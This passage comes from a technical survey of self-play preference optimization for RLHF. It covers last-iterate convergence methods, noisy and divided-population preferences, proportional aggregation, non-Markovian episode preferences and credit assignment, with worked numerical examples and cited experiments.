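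Optimistic gradient descent avoids the slow cases, because its last policy has a gap of order 1/√T in every game, regardless of δ. However, it updates the probabilities directly and has to project them back after each step to keep them valid. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is intractable for neural networks. The member of the family that does resemble standard deep reinforcement learning has no reliable rate.

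In a second footnote, Swamy and colleagues recommend a different algorithm for learning from single comparisons and warn that the rate is slower. They also list the last policy under this kind of feedback among their open questions.

### Playing the average

If the average policy is the good one, a learner could simply play it. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, turn this into a general method called A2L. The learner keeps a no-regret algorithm running internally, which produces p_1, p_2 and so on, but in round t it plays their average so far. It therefore sees rewards against the average, r̄_t, while the internal algorithm needs rewards against p_t. Because the result against a mixture is the average of the results against its parts, the learner can recover them:

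r_t = t × r̄_t − (r_1 + … + r_(t−1)).

The internal algorithm then behaves exactly as if it had played p_t, and the last policy played equals the average policy of the original algorithm. If the internal algorithm is optimistic Hedge and receives exact rewards for all N options, the gap after T rounds is of order ln N / T, for every T. This guarantee is for the original game, with no added penalty. For a million options, the bound on the two-sided gap falls to 0.1 after about 1,100 rounds, compared with 88,000 for ordinary Hedge.

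A2L is of limited use for SPO, though. It is most useful when the players' behaviour during learning matters, as when two firms compete every day. An SPO learner controls both sides of the game, so it can sample opponents from p_t directly and compute the average once at the end. Cai, Luo and colleagues note this kind of shortcut and consider it trivial. A2L also needs a running average of policies, which is easy to keep as a table of probabilities but brings back the storage problem when the policies are neural networks. It also requires payoffs that are linear in each player's policy, which excludes games with a KL penalty.

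With single comparisons, the learner has to estimate the rewards, and the convergence rate drops to about T^(−1/5), where T is the number of comparisons. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many comparisons, while the average policy of SPO needs only four times as many. The slower method holds each policy fixed for a number of rounds proportional to N × t⁴, where N is the number of options and t is the update number. With 1,000 options, the tenth update alone takes around ten million comparisons.

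*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on A2L and reaches a rate of T^(−1/4). Its players observe the average payoff of their two mixed strategies instead of the result of one draw, so this rate is not directly comparable with A2L's. The paper also cites a proof that no method can beat T^(−1/3) in A2L's setting. That limit applies to players who cannot coordinate, so it does not constrain self-play.

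### Pulling the policy towards an anchor

Most remedies for language models change the game instead. As in ordinary RLHF, they penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy, so that the first player's payoff becomes

w(p, q) − τ × KL(p, reference) + τ × KL(q, reference).

Here τ is the strength of the penalty, like the coefficient on the KL term in ordinary RLHF. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the KL terms give the regularised game exactly one equilibrium. The penalty also keeps pulling the policy inwards, which counteracts the spiral. Nash mirror descent is one method that works this way.

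The regularised equilibrium is usually not the minimax winner. In the cycle with margins 1, 1 and 0.4, the minimax winner plays A, B and C with probabilities of 42%, 42% and 17%. If the reference policy is an even mixture, a penalty of τ = 0.5 moves the equilibrium to 29%, 41% and 30%, and a rival that always plays B beats it by 0.18. With τ = 0.05, the equilibrium is 38%, 45% and 17%, and the same rival wins by only 0.02. A policy can therefore converge exactly to the regularised equilibrium and still lose to a rival in the game without the penalty. A developer may want some bias towards the reference policy, though, since it is normally a model that already writes well.

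Extragradient methods add a lookahead step. In each round of EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the policy takes a trial step using its rewards against itself, then goes back and takes the real step using its rewards against the trial policy. The table above shows why this helps, even without a penalty. From 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the trial step leads to the policy in round 1, and the real step ends at 40% rock, 40% paper and 19% scissors. The distance from the even mixture falls from 0.070 to 0.054, whereas the ordinary step raised it to 0.091. The trial policy beats the current one, so the current policy's average reward against it is below zero, and Jensen's inequality no longer rules out progress.

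With exact rewards, EGPO's distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round. If the reference is an even mixture and τ is ε/(4 ln N), EGPO can also get within ε of the original minimax winner in about 1/ε rounds. Convergence is slower in both cases when N is larger, because the guarantee allows a learning rate of at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1). With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.05, reducing the distance by a factor of e takes about 40,000 rounds. Noise adds an error that grows as τ shrinks. If each reward in the same example is the average of k win-or-lose comparisons, the bound on this error is about 160/k, so getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 1,600 comparisons per response in every step.

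Proximal-point self-play uses two anchors, the fixed reference policy and the learner's own policy from the previous stage. In each stage, the learner approximately solves a game with a penalty for moving away from each anchor. The stronger total penalty makes the game easier to solve, and the solution becomes the second anchor for the next stage. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game. Without the second anchor, the proof requires τ to be above a threshold. For a single prompt and a table of probabilities, the method needs about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. In the general result for many prompts, these rise to 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴, so halving the error could take 16 times as many comparisons.

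These methods solve the regularised game rather than the original one because their reference policy is fixed. If the only reference moves with the learner, the regularisation has no effect once the policy stops changing, so it no longer biases the solution. COMAL, a 2024 method for preference games, solves a regularised game, uses the solution as its new reference, and repeats. It converges to the minimax winner of the original game, but no convergence rate is known.

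*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares anchors of this kind in ordinary zero-sum games. A fixed anchor leads to a regularised equilibrium, while a periodic snapshot of the policy or its running average can lead to an equilibrium of the original game. Savcı proves that the last policy converges with a running average if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every option. Savcı only conjectures that it converges from any starting point, and this requires a weak anchor. In larger games, a strong anchor can make the policy and its average converge to a policy that a rival still beats by about 0.1.

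| Method | Game it solves | Guarantee for the last policy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient descent | Original | Gap of order 1/√T |
| Optimistic Hedge | Original | No rate that holds for all games |
| A2L with optimistic Hedge | Original | Gap of order ln N / T |
| EGPO | Regularised, or original with a very small τ | Exponential, or about 1/ε rounds |
| Proximal-point self-play | Regularised | About 1/ε updates for one prompt |
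| Running-average anchor | Original | Convergence from nearby starting points |

All the rates in the table except the one for proximal-point self-play assume exact rewards.

### Tests with neural networks

The guarantees mostly apply to policies represented as tables of probabilities, and the methods behave less reliably with neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports an experiment on an artificial game whose cyclic preferences vary with the context. Nash Prox, the practical version of the proximal method, came closest to the regularised equilibrium. It replaces the separate stages with an anchor whose weights are a moving average of the policy's weights. None of the other methods improved steadily, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise it.

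Zhou and colleagues had better results with EGPO when they trained the small model Gemma 2 2B and used another copy of it as the judge. The best checkpoint beat the reference policy in 77% of comparisons, while no other method exceeded 73%. Against its closest competitor, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), EGPO's two selected checkpoints won only 51% to 53%. MPO narrowly beat Nash mirror descent head to head, but did slightly worse than Nash mirror descent against the reference policy. A single score per model cannot produce this pattern, although the pattern is not a cycle.

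With the larger Gemma 3 4B and a separate judge, Nash Prox beat two simpler self-play methods in 53% and 56% of comparisons. The experiment left out EGPO and Nash mirror descent because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 GPU hours. Neither language-model experiment included SPO, so neither shows how much circling hurts SPO's last policy.

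## Stochastic preferences: noisy labels, divided populations and random outcomes

Swamy and colleagues claim that SPO handles both cyclic and stochastic preferences. Preferences can be stochastic because raters sometimes record the wrong choice, because raters disagree with one another, or because a policy's results depend partly on luck. SPO's objective remains correct when labels are noisy, but SPO does not divide probability fairly between two camps of raters, and when outcomes are random it can favour a policy with a lower average reward.

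### Labels that flip at random

Suppose each label flips with probability e, where e is below one half and doesn't depend on which trajectories the rater compares. By antisymmetry, the expected label for x against y is

(1 − e) × P(x, y) + e × P(y, x) = (1 − 2e) × P(x, y).

Every entry in the preference table shrinks by the same factor. A mixture with no negative payoff in the original table has none in the shrunken one either, so the minimax winner stays the same and only the apparent margins change. With e = 0.2, a policy that would win 70% of its comparisons without label noise appears to win 62%.

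Learning does become noisier. If x always deserves to beat y and e = 0.2, a label is 1 with probability 80% and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Averaging over more comparisons reduces the noise but leaves the signal at 0.6:

| Flip rate e | Signal factor | Noise, 1 comparison | Noise, 10 | Noise, 100 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
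| 5% | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.2 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 2.8 times as many |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 25 times as many |

The last column comes from the guarantee for learning from single comparisons, in which the error falls as 1/√T. With flipped labels, the guarantee applies to the error in the shrunken game, and the true error is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e). Reaching the same true error as with clean labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons.

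Real raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that a Condorcet winner remains the game's only solution under any distortion that keeps each majority on the correct side of one half. A mixed solution can change under the same kind of distortion. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a fifth of the labels flip when rock meets scissors, but none flip on the other pairs. The margin between rock and scissors falls from 1 to 0.6, so the minimax winner computed from these labels plays paper 23% of the time instead of 33%, and rock and scissors 38% each. In the true game, always playing rock beats this mixture by a margin of 0.15.

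A uniform flip rate doesn't change a reward model's ranking either, even though the resulting preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. With e = 0.2 and a clear order A, B, C, the better response wins 80% of the time in all three pairs, which the formula rules out. Halpern and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a freely fitted score for each response, the scores still rank responses by their average win rates. Flips turn a win rate s into (1 − 2e) × s + e, which preserves the order. So in principle neither method has an advantage with this kind of noise, and any difference depends on how well each one averages it out.

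### The experiment with noisy labels

Swamy and colleagues tested this on the simulated robots with a hidden reward by reversing some of the program's choices at random. SPO did about as well as the reward model in some environments and noticeably worse in others, so the paper's abstract overstates these results when it lists robustness to stochastic preferences among the experimental findings.

"A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" offers the explanation that a reward model averages out noise. The model fits one function to all the labels, so correct labels on similar trajectories can offset an error on one. SPO scores each trajectory only from its own comparisons. With e = 0.2, moving up one place in its queue of 100 trajectories raises the expected reward by 0.012, while the difference between two noisy rewards has a standard deviation of 0.11. Two trajectories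 have to be about nine places apart before the expected difference in their rewards is as large as that standard deviation.

SPO also does some averaging, because SAC trains a network to predict future rewards from many trajectories, but the reward model adds a further layer of averaging. The reward model may also have benefited from more labels, since it used 2.5 times as many as SPO in the noise-free version of these tasks. Swamy and colleagues suggest that an iteratively trained preference model might close the gap. Such a model would pool labels as a reward model does and could still represent cyclic preferences.

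### When disagreement is not an error

The flip model assumes that one choice in each pair is correct. But if 80% of labels favour A, everyone may prefer A and mislabel a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the people may prefer B. P(A, B) is 0.6 in both cases, so no method that relies only on P can treat them differently.

Majority voting can correct noisy labels but misrepresent a divided population. If 20% of labels are errors, taking the majority of three independent labels cuts the error rate to about 10%. If the 20% are instead people who prefer B, the same step cuts their recorded support by about half. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace preference shares with majority votes before fitting a reward model, which makes the model's ranking follow Copeland's rule.

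With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of voter, under mild assumptions about the structure of preferences. The time a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Two options and an even split

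Swamy and colleagues motivate SPO with a population in which half the raters prefer A and half prefer B. With limited data or imperfect training, a reward model can easily score one option slightly higher. A policy optimised against that model then picks that option almost every time and leaves half the population unsatisfied.

The minimax winner does not solve this problem. At an exact tie, P is zero for every pair of policies, so every mixture is a minimax winner, including the one that always picks A. SPO's expected reward is also zero for both options, so on average training does not move a policy that starts by picking A 90% of the time. If 51% prefer A, A is a Condorcet winner and the only minimax winner always picks it. Swamy and colleagues say their goal never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy, but here it leaves 49% of people consistently unhappy.

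Small errors in the data have the same effect as in a reward model. Suppose developers ask 1,000 people from a population evenly divided between two options and train against the recorded shares. The sample is exactly tied only about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise, one option becomes the sole minimax winner by chance.

How fast the policy converges on A depends on the learning rate. With a 51 to 49 split in favour of A, the rewards of A and B always differ by 0.02, so Hedge with η = 1 takes 230 rounds to move from an even mixture to 99% A. Stopping earlier leaves some variety, but the amount depends on when training stopped, not on what people want. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy also preserves variety, but not in proportion to people's preferences. In the regularised game with an even reference and τ = 0.05, the policy chooses the majority's option 55% of the time when the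 majority is 51%, and 88% of the time when it is 60%.

### Variety among many options

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* reaches a more favourable conclusion, that training for the minimax winner is likely to preserve minority preferences. It proves that, without exact ties, the minimax winner is a mixture of at least three responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner. If a fixed number of raters draw their rankings at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are moderately more popular than others.

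A mixture of responses need not be a mixture of opinions, so that conclusion goes too far. Suppose A and B are opposing opinions, each with a thousand possible wordings, and 51% of people prefer any wording of A to any wording of B. Every wording of A then beats every wording of B, so the minimax winner may spread its probability over many wordings, but all of them express A.

Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff for a win cannot fix this in general. Their target gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its Bradley-Terry score, so a 51 to 49 split of opinion becomes a 51 to 49 split of responses. No payoff makes this target the game's only solution in every case if the payoff is a smooth function of the preference between two responses, the function is the same for any number of responses, and ties between identical responses have a constant payoff. The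 proof does not cover payoffs that depend on the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, matches this target exactly if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the starting policy is uniform and β = 1.

For divided populations, the minimax winner also has an advantage in average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for people who each make one comparison and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and η here measures how sharply choices respond to differences in it. For large η, every method can fall short of the best possible average by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case, and the minimax winner does no worse than that. Picking the response with the highest fitted score can fall short by a factor of at least about η. Despite its better guarantee on average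 satisfaction, the minimax winner can still ignore nearly half the population.

### Proportional aggregation

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a tiny change in support can switch a policy from always choosing one option to always choosing the other. They want each option's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first, as it does exactly under random dictatorship.

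Pairwise data do not reveal first choices, however. If half the population ranks three options ABC and half ranks them CBA, every pair is tied. If half ranks them BAC and half CAB, every pair is tied again, but now B is the first choice of half the people and A of nobody. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each option's share of first choices. For option i, it is

u(i) = the lowest win rate of i against any other option.

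Everyone who ranks i first votes for it in every comparison, so its share of first choices cannot exceed u(i). The method gives each option i a probability equal to u(i) divided by the sum of u over all options.

With two options this is exactly proportional, so an option with 51% support gets a probability of 51%. It is also exactly proportional to first choices in the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, where three people in five rank blue first and the other two rank red first. The limits are 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green.

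The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. When all three options tie, each limit is 0.5 and each option gets a third. If two of them are each the first choice of half the people, those two receive only two thirds of their fair share. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M options, no method based on pairwise preferences can guarantee every option more than 2/M of its fair share. For 1,000 possible responses, that is 0.2%. The guarantee for a particular table of preferences can be much better, and a developer can compute it from the limits.

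Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists and guarantee every option some fraction of its fair share. To trade one goal off against the other, they multiply each u(i) by e^(β·u(i)), where β is a new parameter that sets how strongly the policy favours the options with the highest u(i). As β grows, the policy concentrates on the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

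In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the proportional policy beat a randomly chosen movie in only 59.9% of comparisons, compared with 77.8% for a reward-based policy and 77.1% for the minimax winner. But it gave each movie on average at least 49% of its fair share, while the other two policies gave some movies nothing. The proportional method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with a share w of the population can raise the probability of its favourite to at most (1 + w)/2, however it votes.

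Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional version beat the original model in 61.6% of comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, which fits Bradley-Terry preferences without a separate reward model, beat it in 85.7% but gave at least one colour almost none of its fair share. The proportional version guaranteed each colour only 9% of its fair share. On general instructions the two methods differed much less, partly because another model had to classify the responses, which added noise. The language-model tests did not include SPO.

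Proportional treatment is a questionable goal when the minority labels are mistakes. If all raters know that A is correct but a fifth of labels flip, Kim and colleagues' rule gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, while the minimax winner always gives the right one. The choice of rule depends on whether disagreement reflects values or mistakes, and pairwise shares alone aren't enough to tell which.

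Exact proportionality can also miss a good compromise. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite, which they value at 10 and everyone else values at 0. They all value one further option at 9. Random dictatorship never picks this common option and produces an average satisfaction of 0.1. The common option beats each favourite by 99 votes to 1, so the minimax winner always picks it and produces 9. Kim and colleagues' rule picks it half the time and produces about 4.5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that random dictatorship's worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the number of options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that random dictatorship can impose a majority's weak preferences even when this greatly harms a minority. The minimax winner can do the same.

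### Outcomes that depend on luck

Preferences can be stochastic even if a single perfect rater judges every comparison. Imagine three policies that each roll a three-sided die, with the number rolled as the reward. The rater always prefers the higher number:

| Die | Sides | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B, with probability 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, with probability 5/9 |
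| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, with probability 5/9 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs of rolls, because A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's sides. The dice beat one another in a cycle even though the numbers on them have a clear order. An agent that maximises average reward is indifferent between the three dice, while the minimax winner plays each a third of the time.

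Changing the 9 on die A to a 12 raises its average to 6 but does not change which die wins any comparison. Maximising average reward now means always choosing A, while the minimax winner is still the even mixture, which averages 5.33. Swamy and colleagues state that if a reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the best policy for that reward. When outcomes are random, this holds only if preferences between policies follow their average rewards, which is not guaranteed when a rater compares single episodes.

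The policy with the lower average score can even be the sole minimax winner. Suppose a cautious policy always scores 5, while a bold one scores 0 with probability 60% and 20 with probability 40%. The bold policy averages 8, but the cautious one wins 60% of comparisons and is therefore the minimax winner. Win rates can also favour the riskier policy. Suppose a careful robot always scores 100, while a faster one scores 101 in nine runs out of ten but falls and scores −1,000 in the tenth. The faster robot averages −9.1 but wins 90% of comparisons, because a comparison that records only the winner counts the fall as one loss, however bad it is.

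A reward model can make the same mistake. Labels that always favour the larger number show that 20 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 0, but not that the first gap is three times the second. A rater whose certainty depends on the size of the gap provides more information. Suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the scores are 0, 0.5 and 2 instead of 0, 5 and 20. The rater then picks 0.5 over 0 about 62% of the time and 2 over 0.5 about 82% of the time. With these probabilities, the bold policy wins 55% of comparisons, and a reward model could recover the gaps from enough labels. Random flips don't provide this information because they are equally likely whether the gap is large or small.

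Comparing totals over several episodes also brings win rates closer to average rewards. With two episodes on each side, the cautious policy always totals 10, and the bold policy wins if it scores 20 at least once, which happens 64% of the time. Rare disasters require longer comparisons, and the careful robot wins more than half the time only when each comparison covers at least seven runs.

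## Non-Markovian preferences: judging a whole episode

A rater who watches a whole episode may care about how its parts fit together. Suppose a robot makes coffee in two steps, and at each step it can add a spoon of sugar or wait. The rater wants exactly one spoon and likes two no better than none. If the rating were a sum of step scores, adding sugar would have to score higher than waiting at both steps, because one spoon beats none. Two spoons would then have the highest total, so no step scores fit this preference, even if they can differ between the two steps.

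Such a preference is non-Markovian, meaning that the value of a step depends on more than the current state and action. It contains no cycle, since a score of 1 for one spoon and 0 for anything else reproduces it exactly. Problems arise only when that score is split into independent parts.

The example assumes that the robot's state does not show whether the cup already has sugar. If it did, step scores could reward the first spoon and penalise the second. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) generalises this fix. If an automaton, a simple machine with a few memory states, can track the relevant history, adding its memory to the agent's state makes the reward Markovian again. The problem therefore mainly affects robots and other agents whose state, unlike a language model's, leaves out the past.

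Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, give two reasons to expect people's preferences to be non-Markovian. Raters watch a clip from start to finish, so early events can influence how they rate later ones, and they give more weight to remarkable moments than to routine ones. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a formal theory in which the same plan can have a different value after a traumatic history than after an elating one.

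SPO accepts all such preferences because P compares two complete trajectories. Neither the definition of the minimax winner nor the one-player theorem requires P to split into steps. Difficulties arise when a standard learning algorithm needs a reward for each step.

### Spreading one score over every step

SPO divides a trajectory's reward equally among its H steps. This leaves the best policies unchanged because the shares add up to the whole reward. Any other split with the same total would also leave them unchanged, including one that gives the whole reward to the last step.

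In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that splitting the reward equally across steps made learning much faster, and Yu's version, which gave the whole reward at the end, failed even on CartPole. Discounting is a likely reason. Their SAC setup multiplies a reward t steps in the future by 0.99^t. In a 1,000-step episode, a reward at the last step is reduced to 0.004% of its size when SAC evaluates the first action, while equal shares add up to 10% of the full reward after discounting.

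Discounting shrinks every total by the same factor when all episodes have the same length, so the best policies stay the same. They may change if episodes can end early, because the totals of longer episodes shrink more. For example, a reward of 0.3 spread over 100 steps has a discounted total of 0.19, while a reward of 1 spread over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of only 0.10.

The main drawback of equal shares is that they don't show which actions mattered. A mistake in a winning episode gets the same reward as the steps that won it. The algorithm can distinguish them only by averaging over many episodes, some with the mistake and some without.

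Averaging fails when the effect of an action depends on something outside the state. SAC trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the current state and action, and Swamy and colleagues warn that a reward for whole trajectories can make good critics hard to learn. Suppose the coffee robot adds a spoon of sugar half the time at each of two steps, and the rater prefers one spoon and considers none and two equally bad. Episodes with one spoon then get a reward of 0.5 and all others get −0.5. At step 2, adding sugar is right if the robot waited at step 1 and wrong if it didn't. The critic averages the two cases and estimates the same reward for both actions, so its estimates give no basis for changing the robot's behavior.

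A policy that sees only the current state has the same limitation. If the state includes neither the sugar nor the step number, a robot that adds sugar with probability q at each of two steps adds exactly one spoon with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%. A robot that remembers its first action can succeed every time.

### The last-quarter experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a preference of this kind with simulated robots. The agent should earn as much of the ordinary task reward as possible, but its total in the last quarter of the episode must stay below a limit, r_max. The best strategy is to maximize reward for the first three quarters of the episode and then limit it in the last quarter to stay below r_max.

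A robot that earns reward at a constant rate and obeys the last-quarter limit, r_max, cannot earn more than 4·r_max in total. With a limit of 100, it earns at most 400, while a robot that earns 250 in each of the first three quarters and 100 in the last earns 850. The paper therefore treats a total above 4·r_max as a sign of non-Markovian behaviour. SPO consistently exceeded this total, while the method with a reward model often struggled to. A policy that ignored the limit could also exceed it, so the total is good evidence only if the last quarter stays within the limit. Swamy and colleagues interpret their plots as showing that SPO's policies take advantage of the lack of a limit early in the episode.

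SPO succeeded despite two disadvantages. First, its policies depended only on the robot's current state, so they could slow down late in an episode only if late states looked different from early ones. For instance, a robot could run until it fell over and then lie still. Second, SPO's stored rewards could be badly out of date, unlike the reward model's. SPO never updated them, and for this task it kept the full replay buffer of a million steps, or 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

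The reward model had a larger handicap because it was Markovian by design. It did not take the time step as input, so it could not reward fast running early in the episode and penalise it later. At best, it could favour a moderate pace throughout, which may be why it often stalled around 4·r_max.

The experiment is therefore evidence against adding up step scores, but not much evidence against reward models in general. The last-quarter rule, like the rule about sugar, can rank whole episodes in a single order. A reward model that scored the entire episode at once could learn this order, and the learner could spread the score equally over the steps, as SPO does. Swamy and colleagues did not test that baseline. Even giving the reward model and the policy access to the time might have been enough. Step scores that rewarded early earnings and penalised late ones would then produce nearly the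 right behaviour, falling short by at most about r_max.

### Reward models that use history

Several reward models already take the past into account. Preference Transformer replaces the sum of step scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with

sum over t of w_t × r_t,

where r_t depends on everything up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip. If r_t used only the current step and all weights were 1, this would be the ordinary model again. Once the model is trained, the agent receives r_t as its reward at step t, without the weight.

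Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefMMT*, process states and actions separately before combining them, so that the model can learn, for example, how hard a robot should push an object in a given position. They compared their model with three others, using 100 human judgments per task and a policy trained on fixed data. LSTM is an older type of network with a memory. The scores are averages over four tasks of each kind, on a scale where 100 is expert performance for mazes and locomotion, and as success rates in percent for manipulation:

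| Source of the reward | Mazes | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian model | 17.3 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| LSTM model | 9.4 | 66.9 | 62.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 41.1 | 83.0 | 62.3 |
| PrefMMT | 56.4 | 88.3 | 73.1 |
| True task reward | 48.8 | 76.0 | 62.6 |

The LSTM model did no better than the Markovian one on any of the averages, so access to history alone was not enough. Kim, Park and colleagues had found that the LSTM model did modestly better in mazes (24 against 20) and locomotion (71 against 62), but their own model scored much higher, with 49 and 84. Results varied a lot between runs in both studies.

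These experiments also don't test goals like the last-quarter rule. They measure success by the ordinary task reward, which in locomotion is a sum over steps, so a perfect Markovian model could in principle have matched that reward. The better models may have performed better because they identified the important moments more accurately, which makes learning easier. That would also explain how PrefMMT could outperform the true reward.

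*RLAF* (2025) trains a reward model on preferences generated by an automaton that tracks progress through a task. The paper proves that the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the true non-Markovian goal if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores sufficiently. It also reports good results in grid worlds and continuous tasks. A reward model can therefore handle non-Markovian goals when its inputs or design let it represent them. However, even with a perfect memory, it cannot reproduce cyclic preferences among whole trajectories.

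### Policies with and without memory

SPO's theory has a gap when policies lack memory, because a single memoryless policy cannot always reproduce a mixture of policies. In the earlier left-right example, the even mixture never changes direction, but the memoryless policy with the same average probabilities changes direction half the time.

This difference doesn't matter when an episode's score is the sum of its step scores, because both versions go left half the time at each step. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, for any policy with memory there is a memoryless policy that visits each state and takes each action there equally often. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) shows how to build such a policy from a mixture by averaging how often its members visit each state and take each action there.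 Averaging the members' action probabilities instead generally gives a different result.

When a rater judges whole trajectories, the gap can be serious. Suppose going left twice (LL) beats going right twice (RR), RR beats any trajectory that changes direction, and any trajectory that changes direction beats LL. These preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the minimax winner produces each of the three kinds of trajectory a third of the time. A policy with memory can do that by choosing its first direction at random and repeating it with probability 2/3.

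No memoryless policy can do this. A policy that goes left with probability q at each step produces LL with probability q² and RR with probability (1 − q)², and no q makes both equal to a third. The best choice is q = 0.58, but a policy that always goes right still beats it by 0.15, or in about 58% of comparisons. Every other memoryless policy has a rival that beats it by more. So no memoryless policy is a minimax winner for this preference, however long it is trained.

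The guarantee for multi-step tasks covers only policies that use the full history, so it does not apply to the memoryless networks in the robot experiments. A network with memory, or one that receives recent steps as input, would reduce the mismatch, but Swamy and colleagues tried neither.

The mismatch can matter even if the hidden reward is a sum over steps, because the win rate can't be broken down into steps that way. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent trying to maximize its win rate should take more risk if it is behind its usual total and less if it is ahead, so it needs to track its total so far.

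Wang, Liu and Jin had already shown in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) that when the preference depends only on the final state, algorithms for problems whose rewards change from round to round can find the minimax winner. For preferences over whole trajectories they used a more demanding method, and they left open whether an ordinary problem with one learner would be enough. SPO's theorem partly answers this question by showing that one learner is enough, though with a reward that changes every round.

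### How much harder is feedback at the end?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a learner given one judgment per episode instead of a reward at each step loses at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. They think any large gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than a lack of information.

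*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that a learner working from a fixed data set needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes with one score each to get within ε of the best policy. The known lower bound with rewards at every step is H³/ε². The extra factor of H, which is 1,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps, comes from compressing H rewards into one number, so it is unavoidable even when the learner knows exactly what each action leads to. Comparisons between episodes give the same dependence on H if they follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

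Both results assume that the goal is a sum of step rewards. Without that assumption, learning can take far more episodes. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an episode succeeds only if every step is right. Any method that learns from a fixed data set may then need a number of episodes that grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps. With 30 steps, their bound requires at least 268 million episodes to get within 1/8 of the best success rate. Nearly all the recorded episodes are failures, and an episode with one mistake looks no better than one with 20. Comparisons based only on success or failure would not help, since two failures tie. SPO would also get no reward from such comparisons until it happened to succeed.

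Agents that collect their own data face similar limits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards, if a single distribution of states and actions can cover what all the policies do. But long episodes are not the only source of difficulty. The paper also constructs two-step problems that are easy to learn with step rewards, but where the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward if the only reward comes at the end.

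The same paper describes a problem with reward models beyond the Markovian assumption. If a learner first fits step rewards to the final scores and then uses them to plan its exploration, errors in the fit can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct them. The proposed algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the estimates of future reward together. SPO also avoids it, because it fits no reward model, but none of these guarantees covers the general preferences SPO allows.

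Equal credit remains common despite these drawbacks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a final reward spread over the whole trajectory as the main method for training agents that use tools, and lists credit for individual turns as an open problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that questions a patient before choosing a treatment. The final reward does not show which question changed the decision, so the agent may learn to choose after one question because that works in common cases.

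A compromise is to give feedback at intervals. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a form of supervision in which a checker labels every k-th step, which takes less work than labeling every step. Yu's method applies a similar idea to preferences by comparing trajectories at several points in an episode.

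## Comparison with learning from a reward model

SPO did better than a learned reward model on a cycle of three options and on the last-quarter rule, but it did worse with noisy labels in some environments. These results depend partly on how each experiment set up the reward model. A cleaner comparison starts with what a reward model computes from unlimited data when no set of scores fits the preferences.

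### What the fitted scores mean

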